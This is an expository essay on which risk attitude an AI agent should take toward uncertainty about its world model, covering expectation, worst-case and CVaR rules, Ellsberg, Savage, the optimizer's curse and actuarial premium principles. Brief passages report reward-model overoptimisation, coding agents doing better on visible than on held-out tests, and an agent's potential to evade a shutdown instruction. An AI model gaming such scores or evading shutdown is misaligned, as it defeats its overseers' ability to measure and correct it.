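# What risk attitude an AI agent should take toward uncertainty about its own world model

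## The decision problem and the three rules

Decision-making under model uncertainty is the problem of choosing an action when several models of the world fit the evidence but predict different outcomes. Statisticians, economists and insurers worked on it long before there were AI agents. It matters in AI because agents now plan with models learned from data, and finite data rarely singles out one model. Such an agent needs a risk attitude, which is a rule for how much the bad possibilities count against the good ones.

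### World models, reward models and belief

A world model is an agent's learned account of how its environment responds to its actions. In its simplest form, which *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats as the core of the idea, it predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers also apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict actions along with observations. Zhu also counts language models as implicit world models, because text describes many events and their consequences.

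The problem arises even if an agent has no separate component called a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction improves as the goals get longer, but the guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with a true probability of one in ten thousand, and an agent that handles sequences of 101 sub-goals with at least half the best achievable success rate, the theorem's error bound is about 0.002. That is twenty times the event's probability, so a very competent agent could still be badly wrong about rare disasters.

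A reward model is trained to estimate how good people would judge an outcome or answer to be. Developers use reward models to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the score is only an estimate from a limited set of comparisons, yet it becomes the goal of training. If training optimises the score too hard, the score can keep rising while true quality levels off or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this overoptimisation.

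Candidate models are the world models or reward models that an agent still considers possible given its data. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to them (in Bayesian terms, its posterior). There is some dispute about whose probabilities these should be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the starting probabilities as the designer's rather than the agent's, partly because designers could in principle write out their preferences but have rarely had the time, and so are unsure which specification is correct. The formulas below work either way, but when an agent applies them while acting, the probabilities are its own.

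### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a gambler choosing among several roulette wheels without knowing how any of them is built. The gambler's uncertainty about which wheel favours which numbers is epistemic: it is uncertainty about which candidate model is true, and more data, such as an afternoon spent watching the wheels, could reduce it. Once the gambler has worked out a wheel's odds, the uncertainty about where the ball will land on the next spin is aleatoric, meaning the chance that remains inside a single model even if that model is true.

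The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model. If someone could measure the roulette ball's speed and the wheel's tilt, part of what had counted as chance would count as missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss. Some researchers want to replace the distinction, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that its usual forms contradict each other. A modest version of the distinction is enough for choosing among decision rules. Given a list of candidate models, uncertainty about which model is true is epistemic, and any chance within each model is aleatoric.

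Luck and model error call for separate treatment because repetition affects them differently. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that good and bad luck average out when an agent runs the same plan many times, whereas a mistake in its model is there on every run. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a setting like driving, where the machinery is close to deterministic, most of the uncertainty is missing knowledge. Researchers use the word "risk" for both, often without specifying which they mean. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers on safe learning agents and found no general definition of risk in the field.

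### The three rules in symbols

For a given action, which may be a single step or a whole plan, V(m) is the expected value if candidate model m is true, averaged over the chance inside m, and b(m) is the agent's belief in m. Each action therefore has a list of values, one per candidate model, and the open question is which function should turn that list into one number. Such a function is called a risk measure. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) showed that this set-up covers most existing proposals for planning with uncertain models. The proposals differ in the risk measure they use.

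The expectation rule picks the action with the highest average, weighted by belief:

Σ b(m) · V(m)

The worst-case rule, also known as maximin, picks the action with the highest minimum over the candidates:

min V(m)

Much of the technical literature calls this "robust" planning. It needs only the list of candidates and makes no use of the probabilities.

The tail-weighted rule lies between them. It replaces belief with other weights w(m), which also sum to one but are larger than b(m) for the models in which the action does badly:

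Σ w(m) · V(m)

The extra weight a model gets depends on the action, because different actions do badly under different models. A distortion function can set the weights by reshaping cumulative probabilities. Another member of the family is the entropic risk measure, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply to belief over models. It is an exponential average with a parameter that moves it from the mean toward the minimum.

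The most common tail-weighted rule uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level a is the average value over the worst fraction a of the belief. To compute it, line the models up from worst to best for the action in question, let q(p) be the value reached at fraction p of the way along, and average up to a:

CVaR(a) = (1/a) · ∫ q(p) dp, for p from 0 to a

If the cut falls within a model's share of belief, only the part below the cut counts. At a = 1 the formula gives the plain average, and as a approaches zero it gives the minimum.

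Papers define the CVaR level in two ways. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, which is their name for CVaR, use the worst fraction a itself as the level, and Rigter does the same. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use one minus that fraction, so a level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of losses. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, follow them, as does *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026). "CVaR at 0.95" can therefore mean something close to the average or something close to the worst case. Readers also have to check whether a paper applies CVaR to belief over models or to luck inside one model, since many papers do the latter.

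### An example with ten models

Suppose an agent has ten candidate models and considers them equally likely. Action A yields 10 under every model. Action B yields 20 under nine of them and −40 under the tenth. Action C yields 14 under nine and 6 under the tenth.

| Action | Value in nine models | Value in the tenth | Average | CVaR at 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
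| B | 20 | −40 | **14** | 8 | −40 |
| C | 14 | 6 | 13.2 | **12.4** | 6 |

The expectation rule picks B, CVaR at 0.5 picks C and the worst-case rule picks A. The worst five models for B are the one in which it loses 40 and four in which it gains 20, so its average over the five is 8.

Choosing C over B lowers the average value by 0.8 and raises the worst result by 46. Choosing A over C lowers the average by another 3.2 and raises the worst result by only 4. In this example, a little caution greatly improves the worst result for a small loss in average value, while complete caution adds little protection for a much larger loss. The numbers were chosen so that the rules lead to different choices, and whether real problems look like this is an empirical question.

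CVaR can also be read as a worst case over beliefs. Lobo and colleagues show that it equals the lowest average an opponent could produce by shifting the agent's belief, if the opponent may multiply any model's weight by at most 1/a. At a = 0.5, the opponent can double the tenth model's weight from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers B's average from 14 to 8. A lower level therefore means the agent distrusts its own probabilities more. In the example, A is the best choice at levels below 0.2, C between 0.2 and about 0.87, and B above that. An agent that uses CVaR doesn't have to get the level exactly right here, though the level would matter more if the gap between the actions were narrower.

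The rules also react differently to errors in the agent's belief. If the probability of the tenth model varies and the other nine share the rest equally, the expectation rule switches from B to C once that probability passes about 11.5%, just above the 10% the agent started with. CVaR at 0.5 picks C from about 6% to 25%. The worst-case rule picks A even if the tenth model has a probability of one in a million, but switches to B if the agent removes that model from the list. Picking A to guard against such an unlikely model illustrates Rigter's complaint that worst-case planning can be overly conservative, giving up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. Whoever decides which models stay on the list also largely determines which action the worst-case rule picks.

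Value at risk, a simpler measure, can look cautious while missing a large loss. It is the value that an action reaches or exceeds with a chosen probability. At a probability of 80%, B scores 20, the best of the three, because its loss of 40 falls entirely within the 20% that the measure ignores. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that maximising value at risk is equivalent to worst-case planning over a well-chosen set of possibilities that leaves out a permitted share of the probability. Here, that set leaves out the loss. CVaR averages over the share that value at risk ignores, so it takes the size of the loss into account.

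No rule of this kind protects against an error that all the candidate models share. If A actually loses 100 but all ten models give it a value of 10, the worst-case rule still picks A.

### Why the choice matters more for capable agents

An agent that repeats familiar actions in familiar places has plenty of data about them. Its candidate models make similar predictions there, so the values V(m) are nearly equal and all three rules lead to much the same choice. More capable agents consider longer plans and actions that nobody has tried, which lead to situations unlike those in their data, where the models' predictions diverge. They also search more options, which makes them more likely to find actions that a wrong model overrates.

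Such actions are hard to rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of plans. The paper proves that, once plans may change over time, every learned model is exploitable unless its ranking of all plans matches the true ranking exactly or one of the two rankings treats all plans as equal. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which an arbitrarily small prediction error reverses the ranking of two actions, and another in which a large error about an irrelevant detail changes nothing. But a reversal may do little harm, since the agent's loss in the first task is proportional to the error and can be arbitrarily small.

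The argument that losses can be large comes from work on objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective produces a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Averaging over candidate reward models does not by itself prevent this, because the average is also a fixed objective.

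*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, provides evidence on the other side. Stronger models showed a smaller gap between their performance on visible tests and on held-out tests, though the gap did not disappear. Greater capability seems both to improve an agent's models and to make the remaining errors more harmful, and it is not obvious in general which effect is larger.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

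Calculations like those in the table show that the rules disagree, but not which one an agent should follow. Axioms of rational choice show what an agent commits to by adopting a rule, but someone still has to judge whether those commitments are acceptable. Insurance mathematics has well-studied formulas for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. However, it developed around firms that spread losses over many contracts, which an agent facing a single irreversible decision cannot do.

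Theorems about planning show whether a rule that is sensible for one decision remains consistent and computable over many. Theorems about safety give guarantees that hold only if their assumptions do, most importantly the assumption that one of the candidate models is close to the truth. In simulations, the experimenter knows the true environment and can measure both the harm that caution prevents and the value it gives up. Experiments with learned reward models make the same comparison in a setting closer to current language models, though the "true quality" in them is usually an estimate.

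Surveys record which attitudes insurers, the public and language models hold, but people can hold attitudes they would reject on reflection. Both too much and too little caution have caused harm in deployed systems, but there is seldom a comparison group that faced the same situations under a different rule.

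## Axioms of rational choice: what each rule assumes

Economists and statisticians often defend a decision rule by deriving it from axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences among actions. Transitivity, for example, requires an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy a list of axioms chooses as if it were applying a particular formula. Such theorems exist for all three rules, so having axioms doesn't favour any of them, and the dispute is about which axioms a sensible agent could give up.

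### Expectation: one belief and one utility

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for the expectation rule in 1954. His agent does not know the state of the world, and that state can include which candidate model is true. He treats an action as a list of outcomes, one for each state.

Savage's central axiom is the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Formally, states in which two actions have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them.

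The other axioms are less controversial. The agent can rank any two actions, and its rankings are transitive. Its preference between two outcomes does not depend on the state, and which event it prefers to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. A technical axiom lets it divide the states into events so improbable that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

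Savage's proof first extracts a belief from these preferences. The agent's choices among bets reveal which events it considers more likely. The sure-thing principle makes these comparisons behave like probabilities, since adding the same extra event to both sides of a comparison cannot reverse it, and the fine division of states turns the comparisons into exact numbers. Each action is then a gamble with definite odds, and the agent's choices among gambles fix a utility for each outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write the result for an action x as

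ν(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s))

where p(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u is its utility for the outcome. The preferences fit only one p and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only one u.

An agent that follows the expectation rule can still be cautious about outcomes, because its utilities can express that caution. If a designer considers the loss of 40 in the ten-model example a catastrophe and gives it a utility of −400, action B has an average utility of −22 and the expectation rule avoids it. Savage's axioms do exclude a special attitude toward missing knowledge. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat every uncertainty like ordinary probability, so a 10% belief that a model is wrong counts as much as a 10% chance on a well-tested roulette wheel.

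### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961) challenged that equivalence in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
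| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets in that choice. Changing the utilities doesn't remove the conflict, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

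The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and black both pay nothing on yellow, while the two combined bets both pay $100 on yellow. The two pairs differ only in this shared payment, so it should not reverse the preference.

An agent with candidate models would treat each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60, as one model. A bet on red wins a third of the time in every model, whereas a bet on black wins anywhere from never to two-thirds of the time, depending on the model. The worst-case rule therefore reproduces the usual choices, but so does a much milder rule, CVaR at 0.5. If the agent considers all 61 models equally likely, it values the bet on black at about $16 and the bet on red at $33 under CVaR at 0.5. Ellsberg's description is closer to this milder rule. He says that people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates,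 though they do not expect it.

The urn example shows that ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over otherwise similar unknown odds, can be orderly and deliberate, but it does not show whether this preference is rational.

### Worst case: maxmin expected utility

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gives axioms that permit Ellsberg's choices. An agent that follows them still ranks all actions transitively. Its preferences are continuous, so small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference, and monotonic, so an action that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. A further condition rules out an agent indifferent to everything.

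Gilboa and Schmeidler's main change is to the independence axiom, which plays the role of the sure-thing principle in their set-up. Under ordinary independence, an agent that prefers action f to action g must still prefer the mixture containing f after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same outcome in every state. Mixing with an action whose outcome varies by state can provide a hedge, which an agent that dislikes unknown odds has reason to value.

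Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two actions finds a mixture of them at least as good. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red or black, in an unknown proportion, and the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives it exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. The axiom allows the agent to prefer the coin toss.

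An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximises

J(f) = min Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), over all P in C

where C is a credal set, that is, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single belief. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derived the same rule in Savage's own framework, so it does not depend on the particular set-up with lotteries as outcomes.

This theorem supports the strict worst-case rule less than its name suggests. In the ten-model example, the formula is the worst-case rule if C contains every weighting of the ten models, and the expectation rule if C contains only the agent's belief. If C contains the weightings that at most double any model's probability, the formula is CVaR at 0.5, by the equivalence that Lobo and colleagues proved. All three rules satisfy the axioms, which do not specify the size of C. Gilboa and Schmeidler do connect their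 result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who considered a worst-case solution reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or is unknown. That condition does not hold for an agent that has useful evidence about the relative probability of its models.

### The middle ground: smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a belief over models but do not treat it like known odds. Their agent maximises

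Σ b(m) · φ(V(m))

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is the expectation rule. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as values rise, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. In Ellsberg's urn, the bet on red has the same V(m) in every model and the bet on black does not, so a concave φ favours red.

The agent in this theory follows expected utility when it knows the odds, and also when it bets directly on which model is true. Unlike Savage's agent, it does not merge these two stages into one. Menahem Yaari's (1987) alternative gives up ordinary independence in another way and reshapes the probabilities instead of the values.

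With an exponential φ, the smooth form ranks actions in the same way as the entropic risk measure that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use for learning agents:

(1/β) · log Σ b(m) · exp(β · V(m))

A negative β makes the agent cautious, and for small β the formula is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance across models. The formula applies the exponential to each model's average return, so the agent is averse only to uncertainty about the model. Applying it to individual returns would also make the agent averse to randomness in the returns within each model.

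In the ten-model example, this rule picks B for β between 0 and about −0.005, C from there to about −0.55, a hundredfold range, and A beyond that. Unlike CVaR, the rule can change its choice when all the stakes are scaled up or down. Multiplying every value by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying β by ten, so an agent with β at −0.001 picks B in the original example and C when all the stakes are ten times higher. This may be attractive in an AI agent, which would then act almost like an expected-value maximiser when the stakes are small and more cautiously when they are large. However, β has no meaning until someone fixes the units of value.

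### When one improbable model decides everything

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argued against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a reply to the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid in New York and one interesting and well paid in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which has a very small chance of crashing. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so it recommends the New York job, however small that chance is.

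I think this objection succeeds against the strict rule, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's version can escape it.

 

Suppose the traveller's credal set contains crash probabilities up to one in a million. Even under the least favourable belief in that set, a crash is very unlikely, and the Chicago job is still the better choice. The strict rule goes wrong because it puts no limit on how much weight the crash can receive.

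An AI agent's designer faces the same issue when deciding what counts as a model. The designer could give the agent two candidate models, one in which a machine part is sound and another in which it is cracked. The worst-case rule then bases the choice on the model with the cracked part. If the designer instead uses a single model in which the part has a small chance of being cracked, the worst-case rule averages over that chance. The expectation rule gives the same answer either way, but under the worst-case rule, merely classifying an uncertainty as epistemic can change what the agent does.

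### Can others lead a cautious agent into a sure loss?

A common argument for Savage's axioms is that violating them costs money. Suppose an agent that uses the worst-case rule is betting on Ellsberg's urn. It holds the bet on red or yellow, whose lowest possible chance of winning is one in three. It will pay $1 to swap this for the bet on black or yellow, which wins two times in three whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Someone then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent now has a bet on black, and there may be no black balls in the urn, so it pays another $1 to bet on red instead. The agent therefore wins on red or yellow, as it would have with its original bet, but it is $1 poorer if the ball is yellow and $2 poorer if it isn't.

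*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines whether sure-loss arguments show that highly capable AI will maximise expected utility. Bales considers a version of expected utility theory with four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The literature contains sure-loss arguments for the first three but none for continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome be worth taking for a better prize.

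The strict worst-case rule violates continuity when the risk is represented as a candidate model. The agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of 10%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent gives up something for almost nothing but does not suffer a guaranteed loss. A sure-loss argument has therefore not ruled out the trait that Harsanyi found absurd.

Some researchers want AI agents to violate continuity deliberately, but only in a limited way. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the agent's task, so that no amount of task success could compensate for evading it. This preference applies to one kind of action that a designer has singled out, so it does not support treating every unfavourable model in the same way.

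Bales also doubts that avoiding exploitation is worth much. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in competitive markets. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control the right trades. Fraud or better information would work even against a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Satisfying the axioms everywhere also takes computation that an agent could use for something else. Bales concludes that competitive pressure may make AI behave more like an expected-utility maximiser, but not exactly like one. This is a prediction about AI behaviour rather than design advice, and Bales assumes throughout that the agent has probabilities, which is the point in dispute in Ellsberg's case.

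The agent in the urn example can avoid a loss by looking ahead. If it foresees that it would later switch to red, it refuses the first trade. But it then keeps the bet on red or yellow. Without the announcement, it could have safely swapped that bet for the better one, so it would pay up to about $32 to prevent the announcement.

Ambiguity aversion can lead people to avoid information and to be sensitive to sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider both irrational. They explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiments as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, someone offering a bet with unknown odds may have manipulated them, so suspicion is sensible, and people carry it over to experiments in which nobody is cheating.

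Defenders of ambiguity aversion, including Siniscalchi (2009), reply that an agent can plan around its own later choices, and that the odd behaviour is a drawback of taking ambiguity seriously rather than proof of irrationality. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that if the evidence does not favour one belief over another, the alternative of picking one and acting on it with full confidence is not especially rational.

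Both sides have a point, but aversion to information seems a more serious problem for a learning agent than the risk of losing money to a clever trader. An agent reduces epistemic uncertainty mainly by gathering more data, and a rule that can make it accept a loss to avoid data interferes with that.

### The optimizer's curse and honest beliefs

The best case for the expectation rule is that much of the apparent need for caution comes from poor estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent choosing the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. That option ranks first partly because of its true value and partly because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable.

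*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the estimate for the chosen option is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error for the best option, which averages zero.

The effect can be large. Suppose several options all have a true value of zero, and the agent estimates each with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of one. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it overestimates that option's value by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

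Differences in true value reduce the effect, though less than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after a reader found an error in the simulation. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the agent picks the best option 73% of the time.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what the agent expected before it saw the estimate. If true values vary around a prior mean with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the corrected estimate is

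prior mean + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (estimate − prior mean)

If the agent knows that ten options are equal in value, τ² is zero, so every estimate shrinks to the common mean and the bias of 1.54 disappears. If the true values vary with a variance of one, the highest of ten raw estimates averages 2.18 above the prior mean. Shrinkage halves this to 1.09, which is also how far the chosen option's true value lies above the prior mean on average.

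When all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage changes the agent's expectations but not its choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the choice can change when some options are harder to estimate than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of one. An option estimated at 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an option estimated at 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. The agent now prefers the second option because its estimate is more reliable, even though the agent is not averse to uncertainty. Adding a tail-weighted rule could penalise the same uncertainty twice.

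All this depends on the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the agent should get it, and a wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. If the ten options are equal but the agent assumes their true values have a variance of one, it halves the highest estimate instead of reducing it to zero, and still overestimates that option by 0.77 on average. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the estimates themselves. If ten estimates differ by no more than the noise would explain, the agent can infer that the options are probably much alike. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) identifies this as the method of both Smith and Winkler and a similar article from the following year.

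Averaging the predictions of several learned models reduces noise, but a search over many plans will still favour overrated ones if the belief behind the average lacks a realistic prior. Errors common to the estimates of all plans do not favour any one plan, but shrinking the estimates toward a prior with the same error cannot remove them.

### When no candidate model is true

Savage meant his theory for simplified "small worlds" rather than the whole world at once, and he admitted that he could not formulate general criteria for choosing them. A learned world model is also a simplification, so an agent may have good reason to believe that none of its candidate models is exactly right.

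Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for this situation. They start with a set Q of structured models, which the agent has substantive reasons to consider, and surround it with unstructured models, which serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. In its most tractable form, the value of an action f is

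min over p of { average of u(f) under p + λ · min over q in Q of R(p, q) }

Here p can be any model, and R(p, q) is relative entropy, a measure of how far p departs from q. An imaginary opponent may replace the agent's models with a worse one, but pays a penalty that grows with the distance from Q. A small λ makes the penalty cheap and the agent fearful. The formula simplifies to

min over q in Q of −λ · log( average of exp(−u(f)/λ) under q )

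so the agent never has to list the unstructured models. The exponential average that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply across models appears here inside each model, where it acts on luck. Caution about luck can therefore express a fear that the model has the odds wrong.

As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes the minimum over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this rule, ordinary maximin, "misspecification neutral" because an agent that uses it follows its models whenever they agree on which of two actions is better. An agent can therefore plan for the worst of its candidate models without accounting for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

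The derivation uses two sets of preferences. The first contains only the comparisons that hold for every structured model, so it leaves many pairs of actions unranked. The second governs what the agent does, so it has to rank everything. An axiom called caution connects them. If the first set does not rank an uncertain action as at least as good as a certain outcome, the agent must treat the certain outcome as at least as good as the action. Someone who does not accept the certain outcome as the default has no reason to accept the rule. An AI agent must also have such a default available, and doing nothing is not always safe or certain.

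The rule's valuations depend heavily on λ. Suppose every candidate model gives an action a 99.9% chance of yielding 10 and a 0.1% chance of losing 100. The action's average payoff is 9.89, but the rule values it at about 9.6 if λ is 50, 5.6 if λ is 20 and −31 if λ is 10. The axioms do not determine which λ is appropriate, so someone has to choose it by judging how wrong the models might be.

The rule also does not protect against a loss that every structured model wrongly treats as impossible. Relative entropy is infinite when p gives some probability to an event that has zero probability under q, so the opponent can make a rare loss more likely but cannot add one that the models exclude. If the models in the last example had given the loss zero probability, the action would be worth 10 at every value of λ.

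## Insurance mathematics: premium principles and dual utility

The axioms of rational choice allow an agent to give bad outcomes extra weight, but don't specify how much. Insurers have to choose an amount whenever they sell a policy. The premium must be higher than the average claim, to leave a margin for a bad year, but lower than the worst claim, or nobody would buy the policy. Actuaries have compared many formulas for setting premiums within this range, and most of them also apply to an agent that is unsure of its world model.

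### Four premium principles

A premium principle is a formula that turns the probability distribution of a loss into a price. Côté, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Risk-insurance parity*, require only that it be law-invariant, meaning that two losses with the same distribution get the same price. For an agent, this means that the price depends only on the sizes and probabilities of its losses, not on which candidate model is responsible for them.

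An agent can apply such a formula by treating an action as its best possible value minus an uncertain loss. Action B in the ten-model example is worth 20 at best, with a 10% chance of losing 60 from that value. The agent calculates the premium for that loss, subtracts it from 20 and compares the result with those for the other actions.

The loss X used below is 100 with a probability of 10% and zero otherwise, so its average is 10 and its standard deviation is 30. Each formula has a parameter that controls its caution, set here so that the price of X is 19. Differences between the formulas then appear when the loss changes.

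The expected-value principle adds a fixed percentage to the average:

(1 + θ) · E[X]

When θ is 0.9, the price is 19. The formula ignores the spread of possible losses, so a guaranteed loss of 10 has the same price. This makes the formula nearly useless to an agent that has to tell safe actions from risky ones.

The standard-deviation principle charges for spread directly:

E[X] + k · SD(X)

With k at 0.3, the price is 10 + 0.3 · 30 = 19. The formula can give absurd results. Insuring against a 95% chance of losing 100 costs 101.5, which is more than the customer could lose. An agent that values actions at their average payoff minus 0.3 standard deviations would also turn down a free 5% chance of gaining 100, because the average gain is 5 and the deduction is about 6.5.

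The exponential principle averages an exponential of the loss and then takes the logarithm:

(1/r) · log E[exp(r · X)]

Here r has to be about 0.014 to give a price of 19.

The distortion principle changes the probabilities and leaves the sizes of the losses alone. If S(t) is the probability that the loss exceeds t, the price is

∫ g(S(t)) dt, for t from 0 upward

where g is a distortion function that rises from 0 to 1 and lies on or above the diagonal, so that it makes losses count as more likely than they are. For this X, S(t) is 0.1 at every t below 100, and the price is 100 · g(0.1). The function g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² gives g(0.1) = 0.19 and a price of 19.

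*Insurance Premium Calculations with Anticipated Utility Theory* (Luan, 2001) studies a family of premium formulas that includes both the exponential and the distortion principles. Each formula reshapes losses with a function v and probabilities with a function g. The exponential principle changes only the losses, and the distortion principle changes only the probabilities.

### The exponential principle is the entropic risk measure

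The exponential principle follows from expected utility. Suppose an insurer with wealth w has the utility function 1 − exp(−r · w). The lowest premium H it will accept leaves its average utility unchanged after it takes on the loss:

E[1 − exp(−r · (w + H − X))] = 1 − exp(−r · w)

The wealth w cancels, and solving for H gives the exponential principle. The price therefore does not depend on how rich the insurer is.

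The entropic risk measure is the exponential premium with the signs changed. The entropic value of an action worth V is minus the premium for the loss −V, and the β in the section on axioms is −r.

When r is small, exp(r · X) is close to 1 + r · X, so the logarithm is close to r · E[X] and the price is close to the average loss. When r is large, the biggest loss dominates the sum. If that loss is M and has probability p, the price is close to M + log(p)/r, which approaches M as r grows. For the example loss, the price is 10.5 at r = 0.001, 15.9 at 0.01, 77.0 at 0.1 and 97.7 at 1.

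Even when r is large, the probability p has some effect on the premium through the term log(p)/r. The premium for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 is 86.2 at r = 1 and almost nothing at r = 0.01. So r has to be judged against the size of the possible losses, which an agent's designer may not know in advance.

### Yaari's dual theory

The distortion principle is based instead on Yaari's (1987) *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, which kept most of the axioms behind expected utility but replaced the independence axiom.

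The ordinary independence axiom mixes the probabilities of gambles, so that chance decides which gamble the agent gets, while Yaari's dual independence axiom mixes their payments. Under Yaari's axiom, an agent that prefers gamble u to gamble v must keep that preference when the payments of each are averaged with those of the same third gamble.

The averaging pairs payments by rank, the worst of one gamble with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and the best with the best. A good payment from one gamble never offsets a bad payment from the other, so the mixture contains none of the hedging that led Gilboa and Schmeidler to weaken ordinary independence. An agent that dislikes uncertainty can therefore accept the condition.

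Let G(t) be the probability of getting more than t, with payments scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The handbook page EconPort's *The Dual Theory* sets out the full list of axioms. Besides dual independence, they require that the agent care only about the distribution of payments, rank all gambles consistently, have continuous preferences and never prefer a gamble that is worse at every level. An agent satisfies them exactly when it ranks gambles by

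∫ f(G(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

for some continuous, nondecreasing function f. The usual scaling is f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

The integral adds up small slices of payment, each multiplied by f(p), where p is the probability that the agent gets that slice. A slice the agent is certain to get counts in full. If f(p) = p, the total is the ordinary average. If f(p) = p², a slice with an even chance counts for a quarter of its value, so an even chance of $100 is worth $25. The same formula works for larger payments once they are rescaled.

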